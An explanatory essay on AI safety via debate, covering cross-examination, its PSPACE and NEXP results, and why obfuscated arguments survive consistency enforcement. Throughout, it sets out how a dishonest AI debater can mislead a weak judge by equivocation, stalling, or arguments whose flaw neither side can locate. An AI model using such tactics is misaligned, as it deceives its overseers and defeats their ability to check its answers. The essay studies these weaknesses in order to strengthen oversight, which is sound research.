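# Why consistency enforcement does not defeat obfuscated arguments in debate

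## What is cross-examination in debate meant to fix?

Researchers at OpenAI proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which did better. When people at OpenAI then played the game against one another, those defending a wrong answer often escaped by changing what their words meant from one round to the next. Cross-examination was meant to fix this by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that does not know how the debate has since gone. The debater may show the judge any answer that conflicts with the opponent's present position. Cross-examination is the main example of consistency enforcement, which means any rule that penalises a debater for contradicting its own earlier or parallel answers.

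Debate is meant to address a problem with rewards. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has little reason to be careful, and no reason to be right when the layperson can't tell the difference. The same problem arises when a developer rewards an AI system for answers that human raters like, once the system knows more than the raters do. A second expert who gains from exposing the first one's errors might change that.

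### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, and the hope is that training has made it answer honestly.

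All of this rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they expect each agent to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. To test the claim, researchers usually assign the correct answer to one side, the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, the dishonest debater, and assume that the two are equally capable.

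"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is ruled out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange does not cover the quality of the beaches, the month of the year or the merits of Hawaii, although a full answer would depend on all of them. It follows one line of attack and reply until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess, and an agent that abandons its line for a new one has in effect conceded.

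The full answer can be pictured as an argument tree, which breaks a claim into subclaims and breaks each of those down again until the pieces, called leaves, are small enough to judge. The tree for a hard question may be far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows only one path through it. The debate moves down that path by recursion, which means choosing one disputed subclaim and making it the subject of the next round.

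In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Elizabeth Barnes, who led much of the later work at OpenAI, explained why a judge who has seen only one leaf of an argument tree has reason to trust the rest. One debater has the whole tree in mind, and the other moves down it looking for a leaf with a flaw, which is a false subclaim or invalid step that makes the argument fail. The second debater wants to find a flaw and can choose which branches to follow, so if the debate still ends at a sound leaf, the judge has evidence about the whole tree. Barnes added that one transcript proves little by itself. It counts as evidence only if the opponent played well and raised the criticisms that mattered, so the verdict can be no more reliable than the opponent's search for flaws.

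### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate using complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P, which is by definition the class of questions that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Suppose one debater may hand it a piece of evidence x. The judge then reaches NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Now let a second debater reply with y. For a question q, the first debater wins only if some x survives every possible reply, or in symbols

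∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula and moves the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof takes two lines because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE question can be written as such an alternating formula, which can be read as a debate.

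Counting primes illustrates the result. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are up to 2^n, which is too many for the judge to count. The rules require her to also state the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, so Bob points to a wrong half and Alice has to split it in turn. After n rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 40, the range holds about 1.1 trillion numbers, but the debate lasts 40 rounds and the judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and one primality test.

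In every round, Bob has to know which half is wrong. The judge does not help him choose, and does not need to if Bob is all-powerful.

The same halving trick works for a long deterministic simulation, such as one of a physical system. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about one step. Irving and colleagues allow the simulation to run for exponentially many steps, but require its state at any moment to be of polynomial size, small enough for a debater to write down and the judge to read. Plain debate cannot avoid this limit. Barnes and her co-authors explain in a footnote that a backtracking search can solve any game using no more memory than the transcript takes up, and the transcript can be no longer than the judge can read. Plain debate can therefore settle only questions in PSPACE.

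These theorems concern perfect players. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020), a training scheme reaches a complexity class if the human has some polynomial-time strategy such that a model playing optimally under it answers every question in the class correctly. This does not guarantee that the human could confirm any particular answer, or that a real training run would produce an optimal player. Irving and colleagues offer the results as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

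### Ambiguity in the human debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team whose main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving tested the game with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought and little mathematics. A typical problem is whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

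Free-form debates fell well short of this, even with clever, motivated judges who spent around an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion back to the stronger parts of their case. The team therefore introduced a structured format. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then raised objections to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round, when the disagreement should be very narrow. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue.

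Structure stopped much of the dodging but exposed another problem. Tight character limits kept both sides from saying precisely what they meant, and a dishonest debater could exploit the ambiguity. The debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y follows. But X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and one that implies Y but is false. When the opponent attacks the truth of X, the debater falls back on the first reading. When the opponent attacks the inference, the debater switches to the second. This is closely related to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure.

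One of the team's own debates gives an example of this. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, X is true, but Y does not follow, because the water level depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which has not changed. If "the iceberg" means the ice and air together, Y would follow from X, but X is false. Neither reading supports both steps, but a judge who looks at only one step sees nothing wrong.

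An honest debater could try to explain that the opponent had used a word one way at the top of the argument and another way further down. Barnes and colleagues report that this worked only sometimes, partly because the explanation was hard to follow and took up limited space. They also could not simply tell judges to punish vagueness, because honest debaters had the same character limit and were vague too.

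The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many more than two readings, so a single question could not settle its meaning. It could refer to the volume of ice under the waterline or to the displacement that the weight of the ice causes. "Weight" could mean a downward force or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the iceberg is a little buoyant in air. "Displacement" could include air as well as water. When pinning down a concept takes more text than the debate allows, at least two readings always remain, and the dishonest debater can choose between them after seeing where the opponent attacks. Recursion makes this worse because it takes a small piece of an argument out of its context.

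### The rule and the argument for it

Under the rule the team adopted, a debater may ask a question instead of making an argument. The question can be up to 200 characters long and must concern something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, replies in up to 200 characters. The copy has no access to the later rounds, so it cannot tell which branch of the argument the debate followed. The questioner can ask several times, for example ten, and choose which reply to quote to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main thread, so the judge only spends time reading the quotation.

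Barnes explained in the AXRP interview that cross-examination treats a statement as meaning whatever its author would have said it meant right after making it, before learning which meaning would be convenient. She had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might later need, but gave up on this because nobody can list every reply to an opponent who is looking for a question the list doesn't cover. Chelsea Voss, who had heard about the problem from Christiano, suggested instead questioning a saved copy of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

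Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small debate about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the subclaim that five of them are at most 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend this subclaim, the dishonest debater needs three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10", a phrase that leaves unclear whether 5 belongs to the second group. The honest debater therefore asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater to define the phrase with inequality signs. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the honest debater attacks the claim that the second group contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the second group would have contained two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 would have been counted twice, and the honest debater would have attacked the step that adds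 the two groups. The dishonest debater could have won only by switching definitions, including 5 when the second group was challenged and excluding it when the addition was challenged.

The general argument for cross-examination is that it helps the honest debater whether or not the dishonest debater's copies answer a given question about the details of its argument consistently. If they do, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to one version of its argument. That version contains a flaw, since its conclusion is false, and the honest debater can direct the debate to the flaw. If the copies answer inconsistently, the honest debater can show two conflicting answers to the judge, who is instructed to hold clear evidence of lying or misleading against a debater.

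A dishonest debater has little room between contradicting itself and committing to an answer that can be attacked. If it answers a two-way question at random, it will give the same answer ten times running only once in 512 attempts on average. If it gives one answer nine times in ten, it will get through ten questions without a contradiction about 35 per cent of the time. But it gains little by this, because the honest debater can treat the common answer as a commitment, quote an instance of it, and attack the part of the argument that this answer makes false. In the iceberg case, if most copies say they meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over. If most say they meant ice and air, it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

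The honest debater can choose the right branch only if it knows what the copies are likely to say. Barnes and colleagues rely on the training set-up for this, since both debaters are instances of the same model. In the interview, Barnes added that the two would share activations, the model's internal state as it computes, so each could see what the other is planning to answer.

A dishonest debater might also try to avoid saying anything definite, and the answer to this is less clear-cut. The debater must eventually make specific claims to advance its case, and if its copy has declined to endorse a claim, the opponent can quote that refusal when the debater later relies on the claim. The team called its own general argument "hand-wavy" and thought some dishonest strategy might still break the rule, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency". They also worried about training,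 because the rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. Since the opponent is the same model, they suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

Human debaters have no saved copies, so the team proposed two substitutes. In one, a player who gets an unexpected answer sends the debate back to the round in question, the opponent confirms its answer, and play resumes from there. In the other, which the team had not yet tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question with only the earlier context. The opposing side wins if it can tell the partner's answer from the debater's.

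### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also changes which questions debate can settle in theory. Barnes and colleagues state that with it, debate reaches NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that may be exponentially long and that an algorithm could check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists generally believe that it is larger. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano express the hope that debate could reward an AI system for giving the correct answer as long as some argument for it exists in which a human can understand each step, even if the argument is exponentially large and no human could read all of it.

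The explanation uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one cell at a time. Suppose the machine runs for 2^n steps and its state, which includes everything on the tape, is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the machine ends in state C, and also names a starting state A and a midpoint state B.

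With a small state the earlier halving would work. A does not lead to C, so either A does not lead to B or B does not lead to C, and the honest debater challenges the half that fails. With a large state, "B" is only a label for something that nobody has written out. In the first round the honest debater can still manage. Exactly one midpoint state follows from A and, on the assumptions of the example, exactly one leads to C. The two must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from A, then B cannot be the state that leads to C, and the error lies in the second half. If it matches the state that leads to C, the error lies in the first. (Barnes and colleagues print these two cases the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

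The method breaks down one round later. The debate is now about the part of the computation that runs from X through Y to Z, and nobody has fully specified the states these labels refer to. Exponentially many readings of Y may fit some reading of X, and exponentially many may fit some reading of Z, even though no reading of Y fits both. After each bit the honest debater asks for, the opponent can still choose the remaining bits to suit whichever half is attacked. This is the iceberg trick again, but with exponentially many meanings instead of two, so a polynomial number of questions cannot rule them all out.

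Now add saved copies. The honest debater may ask a copy from the very start of the game, "What is bit i of the state at time k?" The copy does not know where the debate has gone, so its answer can depend only on i and k. Suppose that for every such question the copies favour one answer, giving it more than half the time. Those favoured answers together form a table, with one complete state S_k for each time k. Nobody has written the table down, and nobody could, but the dishonest debater's dispositions fix every entry in it. (For a bit with no favoured answer the copies must be replying at even odds, and repeated questions soon bring out a contradiction.)

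If the table begins with the true starting state and ends with the false final state, some pair of neighbouring entries S_j and S_{j+1} must break the machine's rules. Otherwise the table would record a correct run, and C would be the right answer. The honest debater can therefore play as though its opponent had announced the whole table in advance. In every round it challenges the half that contains a wrong step. After about n rounds, the debate is down to one step of the machine, from state D at time j to state E at time j+1. A single step involves only the few cells near the head, which the judge can read.

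In this last round, the dishonest debater can describe the cells as the table has them, which shows the judge a step that breaks the rules, or it can describe at least one cell differently so that the step looks valid. If it changes a cell, the honest debater asks ten copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the game about that cell. Each copy gives the table's value with probability above one half, so the chance that all ten fail to give it is below one in a thousand, and a single copy that gives it is enough to show the judge a contradiction. An honest debater faces no comparable risk, because its table is the true history of the machine and all its copies can report the same values.

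Cross-examination handles the "nondeterministic" part of NEXP in the same way. A debater who claims that some exponentially long proof exists could invent different pieces of it for different challenges, but copies of the debater that cannot consult one another have to describe the same proof. Complexity theorists had long known a parallel result for interactive proofs, in which a polynomial-time checker can verify PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover, and NEXP by questioning two who cannot communicate.

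One of the proof's two assumptions about the debaters is that they have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged in December 2020 that both the PSPACE and the NEXP results had needed this assumption. They had never expected real systems to satisfy it literally, but hoped that a trained model could represent problems compactly enough to handle arguments that are exponentially long when written out for a human. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) similarly describes the original framework as requiring the honest strategy to be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

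The other assumption is that once the opponent's answers are fixed, the honest debater can always find the wrong step. This takes up half a sentence of the proof, where the honest debater "can identify which part contains an incorrect step". That is trivially true for an unbounded debater, which can compute every entry in the table and look for the pair that does not fit. But if the machine has a trillion cells and runs for a trillion steps, the table has around 10^24 entries, too many for a debater with limited computation to check. Cross-examination lets this debater read any entry it asks about and guarantees that the entry will not change, but does not help it choose which entry to ask about. A dishonest debater could then commit itself to every detail, answer every copy's question the same way, and leave an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false with no idea which half to challenge.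 In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues named arguments too big for either debater to understand as the next problem to work on, and by December they were calling them obfuscated arguments.

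## What is an obfuscated argument?

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know it has a flaw somewhere, but neither can feasibly locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano set out three conditions for such an argument in December 2020. First, only a few steps are wrong, but they are enough to make the argument fail. Second, the argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a wrong step by working through it in any simple way. Third, neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest debater can only say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

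Suppose that an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and that the honest debater has no idea which. The argument certainly fails. But if the judge asks about step 517, the honest answer is that it is true with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, or about 99.9 per cent. The dishonest debater claims that it is certainly true. The debaters disagree completely about the conclusion, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point about the step. Recursion normally narrows a disagreement until the judge can see who is right, but here it leaves almost no disagreement about any individual step.

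Every step in an obfuscated argument can be short and clear. The argument is obfuscated because the position of its error is unknown, even to the debater who made the argument.

Later authors often describe obfuscated arguments with a single error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater who splits a problem into subproblems and answers all but one correctly, but identifying the wrong answer would take more computation than either side can manage. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can then do no better than guess at random.

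### Lies, ambiguity and length

Debate copes well with lies about things both debaters know, such as a claim that there are five primes up to 10. As Barnes explained to Filan (2021) in the AXRP interview, the team's rules came to include a small score penalty for choosing the next subclaim. An honest debater that knows where the lie is can take this penalty several times, reach the lie, and gain more points than it lost. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses points and finds nothing. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater will probably lose points and find nothing too. Its opponent knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, so it need not knowingly lie at any single step, because each one is very probably true as far as it can tell.

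An obfuscated argument also differs from equivocation, because it can use every word in one precise sense throughout. In the iceberg debate, which involved equivocation, the honest debater knew which step failed under each reading of "the iceberg" and needed cross-examination only to hold its opponent to one reading.

Debate can handle a long argument if the honest debater can still find the error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, describes a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. This works as well for a million steps as for ten, because the second debater can redo the steps and find the bad one. The post then considers computations that include questions to which the debaters' best available method answers "I don't know". The first debater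 can fill in definite answers to all of these and get exactly one wrong without knowing which. The second debater then has no basis for choosing a step and would have to check them all.

A long argument may also contain so many errors that checking it at random soon finds one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a debater, Alice, who defends a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a quarter of the papers she has counted do not. An opponent who checks one of her papers at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her, and ten such checks raise that to about 94 per cent. If she instead says that exactly 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn her majority,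 and the opponent may have to check every one to find it. The error is harder to find in this second argument, even though it relies on 50 of the 99 papers and the first would rely on 66.

A dishonest debater can also stall until the judge runs out of patience by making misleading arguments that look plausible but take a long reply to refute, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses. The honest debater knows what is wrong with these arguments but needs more room to explain it. Against an obfuscated argument, the debater would have no specific flaw to explain, even with more room.

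### The long computation problem

Barnes and colleagues already listed this difficulty, which they called the "long computation problem", among their current concerns in the February 2020 writeup that proposed cross-examination. When debaters have limited computation, the honest debater is not guaranteed to be able to find the flaw in a long or confusing argument, so the dishonest debater can rely on an argument that neither side understands very well.

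The writeup sometimes calls the result a draw and sometimes a win for the dishonest side, because the team's framework treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. The difference matters little. Barnes told Filan she was just as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

The writeup's first example comes from a debate in which Barnes played both sides. The question was whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal if friction is ignored, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for the dishonest answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

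But Barnes, the honest debater, could also see an argument for the dishonest answer that did not mention energy loss. It used the Bernoulli principle: if the height stays the same and no energy is lost, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. Applied to the two pipes, the principle seemed to give a higher pressure in one of them, which should make its water squirt further. Barnes was pretty sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw.

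A judge might still prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and her co-authors did not want to depend on that preference. They wanted the judge to rule on one very small claim, because a judge who doesn't know the subject is badly placed to weigh two large arguments. This only works if the honest debater can identify that claim.

The Bernoulli case is weak evidence. The argument has only a few steps, so the difficulty came more from confusion than from length, and a specialist in fluid mechanics might have found the error quickly. The case does show how someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes rejected the conclusion because it violated conservation of energy, but this did not help her identify the faulty step.

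The writeup also gives an abstract version. The debaters disagree about whether any string of 0s and 1s satisfies some condition Q. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string must exist, but does not know which string it is. The dishonest debater denies that one exists and argues by cases, for example that no string beginning with 0 satisfies Q and that no string beginning with 1 does. The honest debater has to guess which case to challenge, then guess again at each later digit. If exactly one 40-digit string satisfies Q, guessing will lead to it in about one in 1.1 trillion debates.

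### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Both debaters can establish that it does, but neither can find them.

This is possible because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x always leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. The Miller-Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their account of the example, refines this idea and works quickly on very large numbers. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer, and the security of the RSA encryption system depends on factoring being hard.

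The honest debater reports that a primality test has found RSA-2048 to be composite, and supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a composite number. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and that it has none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which.

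The structure is easiest to see if the dishonest debater considers only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Only the smaller of the two prime factors is in that range, so it is the only one the debater has to deny. Each time the debater splits the range, its claim that there is no factor is false for exactly one of the two halves. The range contains fewer than 2^1024 numbers, so after about 1,024 halvings only one number is left, and the judge can check by division whether it is a factor.

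If the honest debater always knew which half to challenge, it would reach the smaller prime after about 1,024 correct choices and so factor RSA-2048. So if the debaters can't feasibly factor the number, they can't reliably pick the right half either. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because every choice has to be right. The post on debate and oracles divides the full range of numbers into many intervals. At most two of them contain a factor, one for each prime, and the opponent can only check them all.

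Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look very different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge should therefore give some weight to the opponent's failure to find a mistake, and almost none to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. They also thought it should be possible to recognise and ban arguments of this kind. The example is useful because the flaw clearly exists and is clearly hard to find.

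Factoring is also an extreme case. A co-author of the 2024 post commented under it that factoring has a very wide gap between having nothing and having a factor. The co-author thought weaker forms of obfuscation were common, such as when a debater gives the best answer it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, an opponent with more computing time could win.

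### One false leaf among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano show in an appendix how to build an argument tree in formal logic that has a single false leaf at any depth, so the problem doesn't require numbers or cryptography. The construction needs only the rule that "X implies Y" is false when X is true and Y is false, and true otherwise.

The dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate knows, has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and makes two claims:

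1. A
2. A implies F

The claims A and "A implies F" together prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is false, it is the first claim. If A is true, it is the second, because a true statement does not imply a false one.

To defend any claim P further down, the debater picks another statement X with a 50 per cent chance of being true and again makes two claims:

1. X implies P
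2. (X implies P) implies P

The claims "X implies P" and "not X implies P" together prove P, whether X is true or false. If P is true, both claims are true, because any implication with a true conclusion is true. If P is false, exactly one claim is false, because an implication with a false conclusion is false only when its premise is true. The false claim is "X implies P" if X is true and "not X implies P" if X is false.

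So a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false. The first split produces exactly one false claim, and no later split can add to that number or reduce it. After two rounds, with B used to split the first claim and C to split the second, there are four leaves. Which of them is false depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| The facts | The false leaf |
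|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

At depth 10 there are 2^10 = 1,024 leaves and still only one error. If the debaters have no better than even odds of telling which side of each split contains the error, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one. An honest debater who guesses at each split will reach the false leaf once in 1,024 debates on average, and in the rest the judge will see a true statement. At depth 20, the debater will reach it about once in a million debates.

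This takes the dishonest debater very little work. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 splits, each with a different statement, but a debate follows a single path through only ten of them, so the dishonest debater can invent its statements as it goes. To follow the error down the tree, the honest debater would have to work out whether each of ten statements is true, one after another, and the dishonest debater chose each one because its truth was uncertain.

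Unlike a real debate, the tree does not have claims that get easier to judge on the way down. Its statements get longer, and a judge would need to know something about A and B to assess the leaf "B implies A". In the factoring example the claims do get easier, since anyone can check whether one particular number divides another. For an obfuscated argument to be damaging, its errors must be spread thinly, and the judge must be able to assess the leaves even though the debaters cannot make the choices higher up.

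### Eight errors in a million intervals

In another example from the February 2020 writeup, the debaters have some ability to judge the claims. They argue about how many numbers in a large range have some property. They can count exactly in any interval up to size C. For larger intervals, they have only a heuristic whose estimates are right on average but have random errors, which tend to be bigger for bigger intervals. They also know the exact answer for a few particular large intervals.

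Suppose both debaters know the true count for one such interval is 500,000, and the dishonest debater claims 500,008. It must then split this total between the interval's two halves. Its heuristic gives, say, 249,990 for the first half and 250,006 for the second, which add up to 12 less than its claim. To make up the difference, it adds 6 to each estimate and claims 249,996 and 250,012. The honest debater knows the total is 8 too high. But it has only the same heuristic for the halves, and both claims differ from the estimates by the same amount, so it has no reason to challenge one half over the other.

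On average, each half contains half of the excess, so the claim under debate is about 4 too high after one split, 2 after two, and 1 after three. The heuristic's own error also shrinks as the intervals get smaller. By the time the debate reaches an interval the debaters can count exactly, the dishonest debater's claim is likely to be correct, so the honest debater has no error to point out.

Barnes and colleagues estimate that an argument of this kind contains roughly as many errors as the size of the original excess, depending on how accurate the heuristic is. Suppose that there are 8 errors and that the full range consists of 2^20 = 1,048,576 intervals of size C. The debate takes 20 splits to reach one of these intervals. If the honest debater chooses at random each time, its chance of ending at an interval with an error is

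8 / 2^20 ≈ 0.0000076,

or about 8 in a million. On average it would take 131,072 debates to catch the dishonest debater once. Each random choice rules out catching about half of the remaining errors, and three choices (the base-2 logarithm of 8) are enough to bring the expected number down to one. The other 17 choices make it very unlikely that the debate reaches any error at all.

When Alice and Bob argued over the number of primes up to 2^n, Bob was all-powerful, so he could work out the correct count for each half and always find the wrong one. Here the debaters can do that only near the bottom of the tree, after the important choices about which half to examine have been made. A larger lie would also be easier to find. If the dishonest debater had inflated its total so much that a quarter of the small intervals contained an error, a random descent would have found one in about a quarter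 of debates.

### Arguments in ordinary language

A similar pattern can arise without any formal structure. A false answer may rest on many substantial claims that each sound like something an honest debater would say and that neither side can confidently call true or false. Some of these claims are false and the conclusion depends on them, but they don't stand out from the rest.

Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best play in a debate could be computationally intractable. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations. As far as they could tell, this was possible for all the physics questions they had been studying. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could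 probably become good at making them with practice.

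## Why does consistent questioning fail to expose the flaw?

Cross-examination is meant to expose a dishonest debater whether it commits to one version of its argument or gives conflicting answers. But if the argument is obfuscated, the debater can safely commit to one version, because nobody can find the flaw in it.

Committing a dishonest debater to its answers stops the flaw from moving, but the honest debater still has to find it with its own knowledge and computation. If an argument has 1,024 steps that all look true, knowing that the false one will stay where it is doesn't help much. In their general case for cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues wrote that against a committed opponent the honest debater "can easily zoom in on the flaw in their argument", but commitment alone doesn't make that possible.

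The two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows what the other knows, but this doesn't help expose the flaw either. When the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is, neither does its opponent or any saved copy.

### Cross-examining the logic tree

Barnes and Christiano's logic tree is small enough to question completely. They did not do this, so the working that follows is not theirs.

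The dishonest debater defends a false statement F by claiming A and "A implies F", where A is equally likely to be true or false. It supports the first claim with a statement B and the second with a statement C, which gives four leaves. If it answers every question as though A and F were both true, it can answer for every leaf without knowing anything about B or C, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true.

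| Statement put to a saved copy | Answer | Why it fits the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | True | The debater has claimed it |
| A implies F | True | F is true on the debater's account |
| B | Even odds | No leaf depends on B if A is true |
| B implies A | True | A is true on the debater's account |
| (B implies A) implies A | True | A is true on the debater's account |
| C | Even odds | No leaf depends on C if F is true |
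| C implies (A implies F) | True | "A implies F" is true on the debater's account |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | True | "A implies F" is true on the debater's account |
| F | True | It is the conclusion |

Every statement the copy calls true holds in a situation where A and F are both true, and statements that all hold in one situation can't contradict each other. So the honest debater will never find a contradiction in these answers, however many copies it questions and in whatever order.

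The answers also contain no clue to where the error is. F is in fact false, and A, B and C can each be true or false, which gives eight cases. The copy gives the same nine answers in all eight, but each of the four leaves is the false one in exactly two of them. The honest debater could have predicted all nine answers anyway, since it is the same model.

The argument is flawed because it doesn't match the facts. An honest debater that could find out whether A is true would know which half of the tree to attack, but nobody in the debate knows whether A is true.

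A deeper tree is no harder to defend. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, but the same policy covers them all because they are all true if A and F are true. Cross-examination does stop the dishonest debater from making up a new statement each time it has to split a claim. The honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate which statement they would use at a given place in the tree, and their answers have to agree. The dishonest debater therefore needs a list of statements, or a rule that assigns one to each place. The honest debater can know the whole list and still not know which statements are true.

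### What a copy's answers can contain

Questioning can establish what a debater means by its words and how confident it is in each step of its argument. It can also make the debater take a position, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes cross-examination as asking an opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. A debater with a 1,024-step argument can commit to "true" on every step and be right about 1,023 of them. None of this reveals where the flaw is, because the copy of the debater being questioned doesn't know.

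In her AXRP interview, Barnes said debate's "magic" lay in "being able to use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is". She was explaining why the debaters, not the judge, should choose which subclaim to pursue, but cross-examination depends on the same knowledge.

Barnes also described a kind of claim about a debater's own past that the debater might be unable to check. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked well in training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state the rule's accuracy on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But an efficient model won't have kept these records. A dishonest debater could then overstate the rule's success by claiming it was right 91 per cent of the time on every part of the data. Its copies could easily repeat that figure, and neither debater would have a record of which parts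 had gone worse.

A debater can give the same answers every time without those answers fitting together, and answers that meet both tests can still be false. Suppose the debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. If its copies disagree about whether 5 is "between 5 and 10", repeated questions will reveal the disagreement. If they always say that there are nine primes, four up to 10 and four above 10, the judge can see that the numbers don't add up. If they always say that there are nine, five up to 10 and four above 10, the answers are stable and add up. The honest debater can defeat this last version only because it knows that there are four primes up to 10.

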